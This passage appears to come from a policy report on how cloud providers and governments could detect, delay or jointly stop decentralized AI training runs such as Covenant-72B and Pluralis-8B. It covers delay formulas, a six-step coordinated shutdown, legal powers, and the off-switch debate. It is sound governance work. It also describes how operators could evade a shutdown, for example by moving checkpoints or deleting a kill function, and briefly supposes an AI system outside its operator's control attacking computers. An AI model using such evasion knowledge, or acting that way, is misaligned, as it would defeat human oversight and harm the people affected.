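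Rebuilding would be slower if Pluralis lost something it could not rent. The passes, for example, depend on a secret signing key. If Pluralis had to replace that key, every contributor would need the new public key before the passes worked again. The first and last stages need suitable chips, which are currently scarce, and a copy of the weights. If Pluralis lost every machine in one of those stages along with the checkpoints, it would have to train that part of the model again. A cloud company that hosts both the machines and the checkpoints therefore has much more power over the run than one that hosts only the machines.

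### Data, code and money

Training data is a poor place to intervene. Lidin and colleagues converted the text to tokens in advance and put it in cloud storage, and peers downloaded it well before they needed it. If the storage company had closed the account, training would have continued until the peers ran out of downloaded text. Most of the text came from a public collection, so the team could have prepared it again.

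Removing code and models from public repositories would not stop a run in progress. Pluralis publishes its software on GitHub, and Hugging Face hosts the finished Covenant-72B, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience models. Removing the software would make it harder for newcomers to join, but machines that already have it would keep working. Removing a published model would not affect existing copies. Covenant AI has also released intermediate checkpoints, from which others could resume the training.

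Cutting off payment works slowly, but the lost funding may be difficult to replace. Eight B200 chips are expensive to run, and few owners would leave them in a project for long after the money stopped. Covenant-72B contributors' income also depended on the price of TAO.

### Cut-offs that came close

No host, blockchain or operator is known to have cut off a distributed training run in progress. Two incidents at Bittensor come close, and they show that people could switch off or pressure a network advertised as having no one in charge.

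The first began on July 2, 2024, with a theft. Someone had uploaded a malicious version of Bittensor's software to PyPI, a public repository for Python programs, and used it to steal the keys to users' accounts. According to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024), the thief started emptying accounts at 7:06 p.m., and the Opentensor Foundation, the organization behind Bittensor, noticed unusual transfers at 7:26. At 7:41 the foundation put the network's validators behind a firewall, which kept other machines from connecting and stopped all transactions. Transactions were still halted about 35 hours later.

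So one organization could halt the blockchain in 15 minutes. This happened long before Covenant-72B, and The Block's report has no information on whether the halt interrupted any training. A run like Covenant-72B would probably have survived a day or two without the blockchain, since its updates were stored elsewhere, but the peers would have had to work without pay.

The second incident was a dispute about money and control. On April 9, 2026, a month after the Covenant-72B report, Covenant AI announced it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant AI's subnets. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, describes these payments as the team's income. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), three people jointly approve upgrades to the network, but Dare claimed that Steeves controlled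 them in practice. TAO lost 15% of its value within two hours of the announcement.

Steeves denied most of this the next day. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he says that he cannot suspend payments and had only sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's subnets, because the subnets were not running. He did not respond to the claim about the three approvers. Dare's accusation remains unproven, and if the subnets were idle, no training run stopped because of the dispute. But Steeves also said that his sales, like any sale, had affected the payments, so even by his own account an investor can reduce a project's income without special authority.

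Around step 40,000 of Pluralis-8B's training, many contributors left at the same time. Avraham and colleagues list an outage at a compute rental company as one possible cause, but they did not establish what happened. Training recovered within a few thousand steps.

### A run without a center

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of centralization in training. In one, all updates go through a single server; in the other, an organization tells the machines what to do and keeps track of them. A fully peer-to-peer run would have neither, so its machines would find one another, average their weights and decide which others to admit without a central service.

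Of the shared parts, the one that machines use to find one another already works best. Pluralis-8B used a distributed hash table (DHT), a directory that the machines store among themselves. Every machine has a long number as its ID, and a formula turns the name of each entry into a number of the same length. The machines with the IDs closest to that number store the entry. To look up an entry, a machine asks the closest machines it knows, which refer it to closer ones until it reaches one that has the entry. Each referral typically at least halves the remaining distance, so a lookup among 1,000 machines takes about ten referrals at most.

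Entries in the directory expire unless their owners renew them. In Pluralis-8B, each machine renewed its entry every 30 seconds, so the directory soon dropped machines that had left. A new machine has to know the address of at least one member before it can look anything up. Pluralis ran machines to serve as this first contact, but in principle any member could do so.

Averaging can also work without a leader. The machines that hold the same part of the model announce themselves in the directory and wait a set time, up to 40 seconds in Pluralis-8B. Each machine then puts the list of participants in the same order by a fixed rule, so nobody has to assign tasks. They divide the weights due for averaging into slices, and each machine collects everyone's version of one slice, averages them and sends back the result. For slice $\ell$ the average is

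$$\bar\theta_\ell = \frac{\sum_i n_i\,\theta_{i,\ell}}{\sum_i n_i}$$

where $\theta_{i,\ell}$ is machine $i$'s version of the slice and $n_i$ is the number of training examples it has processed since the last exchange. A newcomer whose weights are out of date counts with $n_i = 0$. It receives the average without influencing it.

Pluralis used this procedure but let only its own machines do the averaging. If an averaging machine leaves before returning its slice, the others keep their old values for that slice. With four averaging machines per stage, one failure affects a quarter of the weights in that exchange. If all 16 machines in a stage had shared the work, a failure would have affected only a sixteenth, but failures would have been more common. Contributors' connections were slow even without this extra work. After contributors joined, directory lookups took nine to ten times as long,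 and exchanges in the middle stages up to eight times as long.

Admission is the hardest part to decentralize. Without a gatekeeper, one person can join under a hundred names or send in useless updates. Kryś and colleagues describe a design in which each machine provides cryptographic proof of its work and the other members check it. Covenant-72B replaced the approved list with tests of each participant's work, but it relied on the validator to run them. Removing the validator as well would require many members to run the tests and agree on the results, which would take considerable computing.

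In July 2025, Kryś and colleagues found that no protocol was fully decentralized. Neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B, the largest open runs published since then, was fully decentralized either, but each had removed a different central part. Covenant-72B's peers averaged the updates themselves, and Pluralis-8B's machines kept their own directory. Avraham and colleagues say they want a protocol that works without any central orchestration. A provider or government should therefore not count on future runs having the same weak points.

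### Whether a run should have an off-switch

Kryś and colleagues worry about losing "shutdownability", the option of stopping a model's training and use if people misuse it or it pursues goals its developers did not intend. They argue that a true peer-to-peer network could remove even the leverage that data center owners have over a published model with many users. They add that developers of decentralized AI know about this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

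The people who build these systems worry more about who would control the switch. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) argues for Pluralis because he expects users to choose the best models, leaving a few already enormous companies to collect most of the profits and decide who gets access. He wants a publicly owned competitor whose models nobody can withdraw or censor. Long leaves the effects on AI safety to later posts, so he does not answer the objection that a dangerous model would be equally hard to withdraw.

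Kryś and colleagues see some merit in the builders' position. Cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power to a few AI companies. Decentralized training could also use private data, such as conversations or recordings from cars, without the data leaving its owner.

Both sides can find support in Bittensor's short history. The 2024 halt prevented further thefts, and it was possible only because someone could stop the network. If Dare's accusations are true, then in the 2026 dispute one man punished a project that had become inconvenient to him, which is the kind of abuse the builders fear.

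Most of what the builders want requires only that no single company or person can stop the run alone. A shutdown switch that works only when several organizations agree would offer much of the same protection as having no switch. Those organizations would have to be independent of one another, and Dare disputes that Bittensor's three approvers are. Training on private data is also possible with a switch, since a coordinator can stop a run without seeing anyone's data.

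A peer-to-peer network can also have an off switch. To test how Agora copes with failures, Avraham and colleagues connected a temporary machine to the directory and wrote a signal there that made selected machines quit. But a contributor could delete this function from their software unless something checks what each machine is running, as the Authorizer did in Pluralis-8B.

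## What one provider's cut achieves

A provider that hosts none of a run's shared services can still switch off the peers on its own machines. This is partial isolation, because the rest of the run goes on. The main effect is a delay, and its length often depends more on how fast the operator can replace the peers than on how many the provider removes.

### From peers lost to days gained

Suppose a run has $N$ equally fast peers and $T$ days left, so the remaining work is $NT$ peer-days. If a provider removes a fraction $f$ of the peers, the others need

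$$T' = \frac{NT}{(1-f)N} = \frac{T}{1-f}$$

days to finish it. With 20 peers and 30 days left, removing 2 peers stretches the 30 days to about 33. Removing 10 stretches them to 60, and removing 19 to 600. A provider with a tenth of the peers therefore gains three days, and it would need half of them to double the time left.

The formula assumes that the remaining peers can still exchange updates, that nobody replaces the lost peers, that the operator won't settle for less training text than planned, and that a peer-day contributes as much in a small pool as in a large one. The last three assumptions tend to make the provider's cut look more effective than it would be.

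A peer-day is worth somewhat more in a small pool, because a model learns less from each operation as the number of replicas grows. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, $M$ replicas need $M^{0.195}$ times as much computing as one. Progress is then proportional to $M^{0.805}$, and the time left becomes

$$T' = \frac{T}{(1-f)^{0.805}}$$

By this formula, removing 10 of the 20 peers stretches a 30-day run to 52 days instead of 60. The run would then need about 524 peer-days instead of 600, so an operator who pays by the hour would save 13%. The estimate is too rough for the second digit to mean much.

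Replacements matter far more. Suppose the operator replaces all the lost peers after $d$ days. In those $d$ days the run does only $(1-f)d$ days' worth of work, and afterwards it continues at its old pace:

$$T' = T + fd$$

If the operator can replace only a share $r$ of the lost peers, the run stays slower until the end:

$$T' = d + \frac{T-(1-f)d}{1-f(1-r)}$$

The table applies these formulas to the run with 20 peers and 30 days left. The two columns with replacements leave out the small gain in efficiency.

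| Peers removed | No replacements | No replacements, with the gain in efficiency | Half replaced after 7 days | All replaced after 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 days | 33 days | 32 days | 31 days |
| 10 | 60 days | 52 days | 42 days | 34 days |
| 19 | 600 days | 335 days | 63 days | 37 days |

Removing 19 of 20 peers therefore delays the operator by a year and a half or by less than a week, depending on whether it can find new ones. A single provider has little influence over that, but the current shortage of chips for rent makes replacements harder to find, at least for peers as expensive as Covenant-72B's.

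An operator left with a few peers and no replacements could also avoid the 600-day wait by moving to the final phase of pretraining early and accepting a weaker model. Covenant-72B's final phase was short, using 14.2 billion of the 1.1 trillion training tokens, drawn from higher-quality text. This phase would take about a day with the average number of contributing peers, or about 18 days with a single peer.

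### Covenant-72B's spare peers

Lidin and colleagues set up Covenant-72B to have slightly more active peers than the run could use, so that another peer could quickly replace one that dropped out. On average, 24.4 peers were active and 16.9 contributed to the model. The rewards also encouraged new peers to join when others left.

Some of the 7.5 surplus peers had failed the validator's checks, so not all of them could have replaced peers that a provider removed. The run had places for 20 contributors, and on average about three stayed empty. The validator would presumably have filled an empty place if a usable spare peer had been available, so in any round with an empty place the reserve was probably zero. A provider could also have happened to switch off a peer that contributed nothing, which would not have slowed the run.

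The same run supports the assumption that an operator short of peers will train for longer rather than on less text. When fewer peers took part than planned, the team held the learning rate (the size of the training steps) constant for 13,500 steps before lowering it again. At 30 steps per round, this added 450 rounds, or 6.6 days. The shortfall, from 20 peers to 16.9, had the same effect as a 15.5% cut.

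### Pluralis-8B's turnover

Pluralis-8B lost contributors constantly but hardly slowed down. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times in about five weeks, while the pool stayed at roughly 60. Avraham and colleagues received 3.3 million requests to join, many of them repeats from the same machines, and rejected nearly all of them, mostly because the run was full. Those who got in had typically waited about six hours.

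When the run first opened, its 60 places filled within two days. A newcomer took about seven hours to become useful, spending 400 steps catching up with the current weights and another 100 warming up its optimizer's records.

These figures give an idea of what a provider could have achieved by removing 30 of the 60 contributors. If the run's own machines were all of one type, the contributors supplied about 44% of the computing power, so $f$ would be about 0.22. If it took two days to replace the removed contributors and seven hours to catch up, $fd$ would be about half a day. A second or third cut might have had a larger effect, because only tens of machines sent requests to join on a typical day.

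Even half a day may be too much, since the run had computing power to spare in the places where contributors worked. A pipeline moves at the pace of its slowest stage. With equally strong stages and no spare capacity, the formula becomes

$$T' = \frac{T}{1-\max_s f_s}$$

where $f_s$ is the fraction of stage $s$ that the provider removes. Take seven stages of 16 machines each. Removing 8 machines spread evenly slows the run by 7%, but removing 8 from the same stage halves its speed until the operator brings in more.

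In Pluralis-8B, the last stage was the slowest, and it ran only on Pluralis's own machines. The team gave the five middle stages more machines than they needed so that departures would not slow the run. Machines in those stages used only about 20% of their theoretical speed for useful training calculations, compared with 39% in the first stage. If Pluralis's four machines in each middle stage had also reached 39%, they could have done about 70% of the work alone. Removing every volunteer would then have lengthened the run from 30 days to about 43, rather than the 54 that the simple formula gives.

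In the first of two experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, the team reduced each middle stage from 16 machines to 8 and later added and removed others. The model's error at each step stayed close to that of an undisturbed run. Each step ended only after the machines had processed 2,048 pieces of text, so steps took longer with fewer machines, but the model learned about as much from each one.

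The second experiment looks more promising for a provider trying to disrupt a run. The team made machines fail while they averaged their weights, at first in every fifth exchange and later in every one. Learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed an exchange, and it recovered once the failing machines were gone.

Removing 15% of the machines would not necessarily cripple a run, because the harm came from machines that stayed in the run and kept training while their weights drifted away from the others'. When a provider shuts a machine down, the directory soon drops it and the rest can average completely again. A provider that degraded its customers' connections instead would come closer to reproducing the harm, but machines in Pluralis-8B quit after repeated failures, so the effect would fade within about an hour. The 85% figure also comes from a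 single run of a small model, during which the kind of failure changed.

### Why random losses are a weak guide

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* provides the best evidence on losing many full replicas at once, in an experiment on using spare chips. The experiment imitated computing power that is available only at night by adding replicas to a run that had four and later removing them. In the most extreme version, the run dropped from 16 replicas to 4, a cut of 75%. The finished model scored 60.7 on text tasks, compared with 60.6 for a model trained on four replicas throughout.

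The training times also fit the delay formula. The extra replicas were present for half of the work. If speed is proportional to the number of replicas, adding a share $s$ should reduce the training time to

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2(1+s)}$$

of the original. For additions of 25%, 50%, 100% and 300%, this gives 0.90, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.625. The published times are 0.90, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.62. The match is so close that the times may come from counting steps instead of from a clock. And these were planned departures, which the system could prepare for.

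The failure tests in the same paper involve far more losses but are less useful here, because the simulated chips fail independently and later come back. Eight replicas on 1.2 million such chips lose 12% of their useful work, which is like a permanent 12% cut spread thinly over the whole run. The simulation's settings cover only chips, so the syncer, which combines the updates, never fails.

A cloud company that hosts 30 contributors to a training run can switch them all off in a minute. By comparison, contributors left Pluralis-8B about 18 times a day. If they had left independently of one another at that rate, the chance of exactly 30 leaving in a given hour would have been about $3 \times 10^{-37}$.

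The real departures were not independent either. Around step 38,000, a large loss of machines in one middle stage slowed the whole run, perhaps in the same event as the mass departure around step 40,000. Avraham and colleagues' data on the contributors' hardware make an outage at a compute rental company a more plausible cause. Half of the machines had at least 504 GB of memory, several times as much as a good gaming computer, and 22% used the L40S, a data center card. Many of the volunteers probably used servers, and some may have rented them, so one company could have hosted a larger share of the run than the phrase "consumer graphics cards" suggests.

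Ordinary turnover also affected only the middle stages, where contributors came and went, so it doesn't show what would happen if the run lost Pluralis's machines in the first and last stages. Contributors who drop out also often return. Of the 208 clients admitted to Pluralis-8B, 106 later rejoined. A provider that closes an account can prevent that, at least on its own machines.

People may also react differently to a deliberate cut than to a broken chip, and no technical test covers these reactions. The operator may move its checkpoints and spread its machines over more companies. But contributors elsewhere may leave because they fear legal trouble, and then the cut would remove more peers than the provider hosts.

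### What the survivors can restart

In a run with full replicas, every peer holds a complete set of weights. Even if 19 of 20 peers are cut off, the last one can restart the training. A newcomer to a run like Covenant-72B would have to download about 145 GB. The peers' upload limit can be read two ways. At the slower reading, 110 megabits per second, one survivor could send the weights in about three hours, and the newcomer could then pass them on.

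The remaining peers would lose very little work. When a peer is removed, the run loses that peer's current round, which is at most 20 minutes of training, and its unsent updates. Even if providers found and removed every peer, the operator could restart from any checkpoint stored elsewhere.

A run with pipeline parallelism can lose part of its model for good, but only if every machine with that part disappears and no checkpoint survives. Suppose the model has seven stages with $n$ copies each, and a provider hosts half of all the machines, scattered at random. The chance that it has every copy of at least one stage is about

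$$1 - \left(1 - 0.5^n\right)^7$$

The chance that a provider has all the copies of at least one stage by luck is 87% with two copies per stage, 36% with four and 0.01% with sixteen. Pluralis-8B had about sixteen machines in each middle stage, so this would hardly ever happen.

The first stage was different because losing its eight machines would have stopped the training until Pluralis replaced them. Those machines supplied only a tenth of the run's computing power, and by the simple formula, losing a tenth extends a 30-day run to just 33 days. With the latest checkpoint, Pluralis would have had to repeat at most about seven hours of work. A provider's share of the computing power is therefore a poor measure of how much it can disrupt a pipeline.

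Blocking the network between two groups of machines can also split one training run into two. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes the underlying tradeoff with an idea from database theory. When a connection breaks, a system can either keep all its copies identical or let both sides continue working, but it can't do both. Ordinary training requires identical copies, so it stops, while low-communication training lets the copies differ somewhat so that it can continue.

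The effect of a split depends on where the shared services are, though this is inferred from the designs, not from a test. In Decoupled DiLoCo, only the replicas that can still reach the syncer continue the shared run. The others can keep training, but each on its own. If 20 peers average their updates directly with one another and a block divides them into two groups of 10, both groups can continue. Each group would need 52 to 60 days to do the work that all 20 would have finished in 30, and the result would be two models.

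The block would not split a run like Covenant-72B if both sides could still reach the same storage company and the validator. A pipeline can continue only on a side that has at least one machine for every stage.

Reconnecting the groups after a few hours would probably do little harm. In the original DiLoCo experiments, replicas trained separately for 1,000 steps at a time, and the model became only slightly worse. At Covenant-72B's pace, 1,000 steps take about 12 hours. If the groups were separated for weeks, the average of their two models might be worse than either, but the operator could keep one model and copy it to the other group's machines.

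### What a partial cut is good for

A cut by one provider is a poor way to stop the computation, the most obvious aim, because it stops only that provider's share. Blocking the exchange of updates has the same effect on the rest of the run as switching the provider's machines off. But blocking updates leaves the provider with a replica that can still train alone, so it makes sense mainly as a way to preserve that replica for investigators.

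One provider's cut does not necessarily raise the operator's computing bill. If the operator doesn't replace the lost machines, the run uses the same number of peer-days over a longer time. The cut becomes expensive when the operator has to find new machines at short notice in a tight market, or when the delay makes the model less valuable to it.

A provider can't secure the weights when other companies host full copies, but it may be able to give the authorities a copy. If it saves a peer's disks and memory before switching the peer off, investigators can test what the unfinished model can do. They may also find the training code and the addresses with which the peer exchanged updates. In a concealed run, these addresses could be the first real evidence of who the other hosts are. The information from one peer out of 20 may therefore be much more useful than the removal of a twentieth of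 the computing.

A provider gets less of the model from a pipeline machine, about a seventh in Pluralis-8B, but that machine's directory lists other machines in the same stage. If the customer uses confidential computing, the provider may be unable to read the weights or the addresses from memory, though it can still record where the traffic goes.

When a provider cuts off machines, the operator may notice. In Pluralis-8B a lost machine soon dropped out of the directory, and in Covenant-72B a missing update would have been visible after one round. The operator might not conclude that a provider has acted, because one more departure looks ordinary in a run that loses 18 machines a day. It would look unusual if ten machines from the same company disappeared together, and the operator would know the provider had acted if it sent a letter closing the customer's account.

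A cut does nothing about finished copies, which can run wherever someone has suitable hardware. It also comes too late for checkpoints that have already left, each of which is a working model with somewhat less training. The delay itself shrinks as a run nears its end. Without replacements, the extra time is

$$T' - T = \frac{fT}{1-f}$$

so removing half the peers gains 30 days when 30 are left, but only two when two are left.

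### Cutting at once or waiting

The delay caused by one provider's cut is seldom enough reason to make the cut immediately. Suppose a provider hosts 2 of 20 peers, the run has 30 days left, and other providers might be ready to act in three days. If the operator can't replace the peers, a cut today delays the run by 3.3 days and a cut in three days delays it by 3.0, so waiting loses about eight hours of delay. If the operator can replace them within a week, either cut delays the run by 0.7 days, so waiting loses nothing. If the other providers never act, the first one can still make the cut later.

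Cutting early, by contrast, can spoil a joint action that would stop far more than two peers, because the operator may use the three days to move checkpoints and rent machines from companies nobody is watching.

A provider should usually wait for others to act before cutting off the run if its own share is small, the run uses full replicas, nobody is in immediate danger and there is a realistic prospect that the others will act. This approach best suits a concealed training run. While it waits, the provider can save evidence, record traffic destinations and refuse the customer additional machines. It also needs a deadline, well before the run is likely to finish, after which it acts alone. Without a deadline, waiting can become an excuse for hosting the run to the end.

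A provider should cut off its machines at once when they are doing harm that the cut would end. If an AI system outside its operator's control is using them to attack other computers, every hour matters, and the remaining peers should not affect the decision. The provider should also act at once if its machines are running copies of a dangerous model. The copies do not depend on one another, so a provider with a tenth of them can immediately stop a tenth of the activity on its own. It still makes sense to preserve a copy for investigators, as long as this does not leave the system connected.

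Speed also matters when the provider holds something the rest of the run lacks. If it hosts the only complete set of weights, or every copy of one stage together with the checkpoints, cutting the network first may prevent the model from being copied elsewhere. A fast data center link can transfer the weights in under a minute, so a provider that sees a transfer begin has no time to call other companies.

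In other cases a sudden cut is unnecessary. A company that cooperates can halt its own run, and an open community project will usually answer questions. If the provider has only a statistical match between a customer's traffic and a suspected run, the customer is probably innocent, and the provider should ask the customer or look for better evidence. If it has to act before it is sure, it should pause the machines instead of deleting them. A pause stops the provider's share of the run just as well, and the provider can undo it.

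## How providers and governments can act together

Providers that each host part of a run can stop far more of it together than any one can alone. But they have to identify the run jointly, and someone with the authority to do so has to order each cut. No companies or governments are known to have done this to a training run. The published runs show what each step would require, and police have some experience of shutting down networks of hacked computers in many countries at once.

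### Six steps

A joint stop takes six steps, and the participants should share as little as possible at each one. If each person who knows the plan had a 2% chance of leaking it, for example, the chance of a leak would be 18% with 10 people and 45% with 30.

Several steps use a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Identical files have identical hashes, so two companies can check whether they hold the same file without showing it to each other.

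| Step | Minimum to share | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the machines belong to one run | Times of each suspicious customer's data exchanges, without names | The match disappears over more rounds |
| List hosts and shared services | Host, country, a contact who can act, and whether the machine has a full copy of the weights | Machines exchange data with addresses missing from the list |
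| Preserve evidence | Who holds each copy, and its hash | A copy won't open, or its hash has changed |
| Cut at the same time | A time, and a signal to go ahead or call it off | New updates appear after that time |
| Block restarts | Account identifiers, storage addresses, hashes of checkpoints | A new customer downloads a file of the model's size and then starts exchanging data in the same rhythm |
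| Check that the run has ended | Each host's last round, and the location of every known copy | A later checkpoint turns up, or a copy is missing |

The first step works best for runs that exchange data in bursts. In Covenant-72B, an exchange took about 70 seconds of each 1,270-second round. The exchanges of two unrelated jobs with that rhythm would overlap with a chance of about 140/1,270, or 11%. If the timing of unrelated jobs wanders randomly from one round to the next, the chance of ten overlaps in a row is

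$$0.11^{10} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-10}$$

Two providers with 168 suspicious servers each would have about 28,000 pairs to compare, and even then a false match would be very unlikely.

The timing of real jobs is not fully random. Two unrelated customers who both back up their work every 20 minutes, starting on the hour, would have matching bursts of traffic all day. Irregular events are better evidence of a shared run, because when a slow peer delays one round by three minutes, that round is late at every provider. Matching bursts does not work for training methods that spread their traffic evenly.

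A provider with legal authority to look inside the machines could compare hashes of the weights instead. By design, all replicas in a run should have the same weights right after an exchange, so matching hashes would show that the machines belong to the same run. Nobody has published a test of this, and tiny rounding differences between chips could make the hashes differ even within one run, so a mismatch would be only weak evidence that the runs are separate.

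Without this kind of evidence, a customer can deny everything. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a blog post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, raises this problem for the case where authorities discover one of an operator's many small sites.

For the second step, investigators can estimate how many hosts they have missed with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose they find 15 peers in a storage company's logs and 12 in the providers' own traffic records, with 9 on both lists. The estimated total is $15 \times 12 / 9 = 20$, of which the investigators know 18. The estimate is too low if some peers are easy to find in both sources while others are hard to find in either.

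The third step has to come before the cut, because the contents of a machine's memory disappear when it loses power. A cloud company can often copy a virtual machine's disk while the machine runs. On a bare server that the customer controls, copying may mean interrupting the job, which could warn the operator.

The faster the other peers notice a loss, the closer together the cuts must be. In Covenant-72B, a missing update would have shown up at the end of the round, so the hosts would have had up to 20 minutes. Machines in Pluralis-8B renewed their directory entries every 30 seconds, which would have left perhaps a minute. Each host should block the network before pausing the machines. The participants should agree in advance whose absence would cancel the action. They should go ahead without a company that hosts 2 of 20 peers, but should probably wait for the company that stores the checkpoints.

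To keep a training run from restarting elsewhere, providers have to recognize a customer that another provider has just cut off. Sharing lists of names with competitors could break privacy and competition law. Instead, a government agency or another neutral body could hold the list and answer only yes or no when a provider asks about a new customer.

### Proof that a run has ended

A few days without activity are weak evidence that isolation has worked, because an operator could rebuild most shared services in that time or wait a month before resuming. To prove it has worked, investigators must see no new round or checkpoint during a long period of monitoring, and must be able to say where every known copy of the weights is and why nobody can continue training from it.

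Investigators can use storage logs to list possible copies of the weights. In a run like Covenant-72B, any download of about 145 GB could be a full set. The logs don't record what happened to a copy after the download. In a pipeline run, investigators have to track copies of each stage, because someone could assemble the model from stages saved on different machines.

Investigators can also compare the preserved copy with a suspicious model that turns up months later to see whether that model descends from the run they stopped. This works because further training changes the weights only gradually.

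Nobody can account for every copy of the weights from an open run. At least 70 peers held the full weights of Covenant-72B at some point, and Covenant AI published intermediate checkpoints for anyone to download. Authorities could honestly announce only that this network has stopped training and that they know of nobody who has continued. They might be able to make a stronger statement about a concealed run with a handful of hosts, but if even one copy is missing, they can say only that the run has stopped for now, not that it has ended.

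### Who may order what

A provider can act fastest under its own contract. Standard cloud contracts let a provider suspend a customer immediately for reasons such as illegal use or a security threat. An honest customer training a model gives the provider no such reason, so a provider that suspends the customer anyway may owe damages. Providers that want to take part in joint stops should therefore add a clause letting them pause a training job under stated conditions, such as a request from a named authority.

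The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to the developer, which the Act calls the "provider", and do not let the Commission order a cloud company to switch off a customer.

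The Act also largely exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, so it does little to regulate an unfinished run. Developers do have one earlier duty, which is to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass $10^{25}$ FLOP.

The US government has no general power under federal law to halt a training run on the grounds that the model might be dangerous. But courts can authorize the seizure of machines in a criminal investigation. In a declared emergency, the president can also forbid American companies to do business with a foreign operator, which would require them to close its accounts.

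The Commerce Department's export rule of November 2026 is the closest thing to a federal rule on rented computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license to deliver advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide significant computing to companies based in Macau, China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule adds up the computing of "linked data centers", which share work and data as one system. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad when their use changes. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a license is also needed when the customer is elsewhere but the remote machines train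 a model for one of these companies.

This rule would do little against a pooled run. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the rule's threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Covenant-72B had the equivalent of about 360 at its peak, so it would have stayed below the threshold even if every peer had worked for a Chinese company. Data centers that already sold such access have 90 days to obtain a license, which is longer than the whole Covenant-72B run took. Those that fail to get one face export restrictions later, but no official shuts down the run itself.

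The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the responsible agency used to say its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity. The agency had also supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought new legislation was necessary.

State law mainly requires developers to disclose information. According to Rahman's summary, California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP to publish safety information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. The law gives the state a reason to ask questions but no way to stop a training run.

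Authorities can now get evidence from other countries faster, but the rules mostly cover stored data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American company has to hand over data it controls even if the servers are abroad. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, lets a court or prosecutor in one member state order data directly from a service provider in another, normally within ten days and within eight hours in an emergency. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets its members ask one another to preserve data quickly.

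Investigators could use these tools to obtain logs, account records and possibly checkpoints, but not to stop a computation in another country. The tools also normally require a criminal investigation, and training a model is not in itself a crime in most places.

### A run in three countries and in private homes

A hypothetical training run has 20 replicas and 30 days left. Eight replicas are on servers rented from two American companies, six are in German data centers and four are in Chinese ones. The last two are each split among 30 home computers spread across the same three countries. All 20 replicas exchange updates through an American storage company. The operator hasn't hacked anyone, but regulators have good reason to think the finished model would be dangerous.

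In the United States, the storage company and the two hosts can act at once if their contracts allow it. Otherwise, the government needs either evidence of a crime or a declared emergency that involves a foreign operator. In Germany, police may seize property to avert an immediate danger, but whether an unfinished model counts as one is an open legal question. The European Commission can write to the developer if it knows who that is.

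American and German orders have no force at the Chinese data centers, so only the Chinese authorities can stop the four replicas there against their hosts' will. Under China's Data Security Law, even a host that wants to help with evidence needs government approval before giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police.

Police generally need a warrant to enter a home, so reaching 60 home computers could require 60 warrants from courts in three countries, against people who may have broken no law. Internet companies could block the storage addresses, but the operator can change them.

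If the Americans and Germans act and the operator finds no replacements, the remaining six replicas need about 100 days to finish the run instead of 30. If China also acts, only the two replicas in private homes remain, and they need about 300 days. The home computers provide a small part of the computing, but they hold two complete copies of the model, so the authorities could not declare the run over until they had dealt with enough of them.

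### Whether the US–China channel would help

After a summit in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a direct line for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese version uses "AI" instead, and neither text defines "incident".

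Later statements don't make clear whether the US-China warning channel would cover the invented run. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a channel for either government to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. A run by private contributors in several countries does not obviously belong to either government. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what either side should do after a warning.

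Outside experts have narrower cases in mind for the US-China channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An unfinished model has done neither, so the channel would fit much better if an AI system had broken into machines in both countries and was training on them.

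Triolo adds that each country would first need its own rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two countries would then have to agree on a threshold. Even if such a channel worked, it would only pass on a warning. It would not oblige China to switch anything off, and Germany would have to learn of the incident some other way.

The presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, did not visibly settle any of this. Its reported result on AI was an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this understanding. Xi Jinping called for more coordination against AI safety risks, but Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) also reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries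 opposed the new American export rule. A US official who knew of Chinese replicas in a dangerous run would at least have someone to call, but what happened next would depend on Beijing.

### What happened to two botnets

A botnet is a network of hacked computers that criminals control remotely. Police have been taking down botnets for years, and the best of these operations closely resemble a joint stop.

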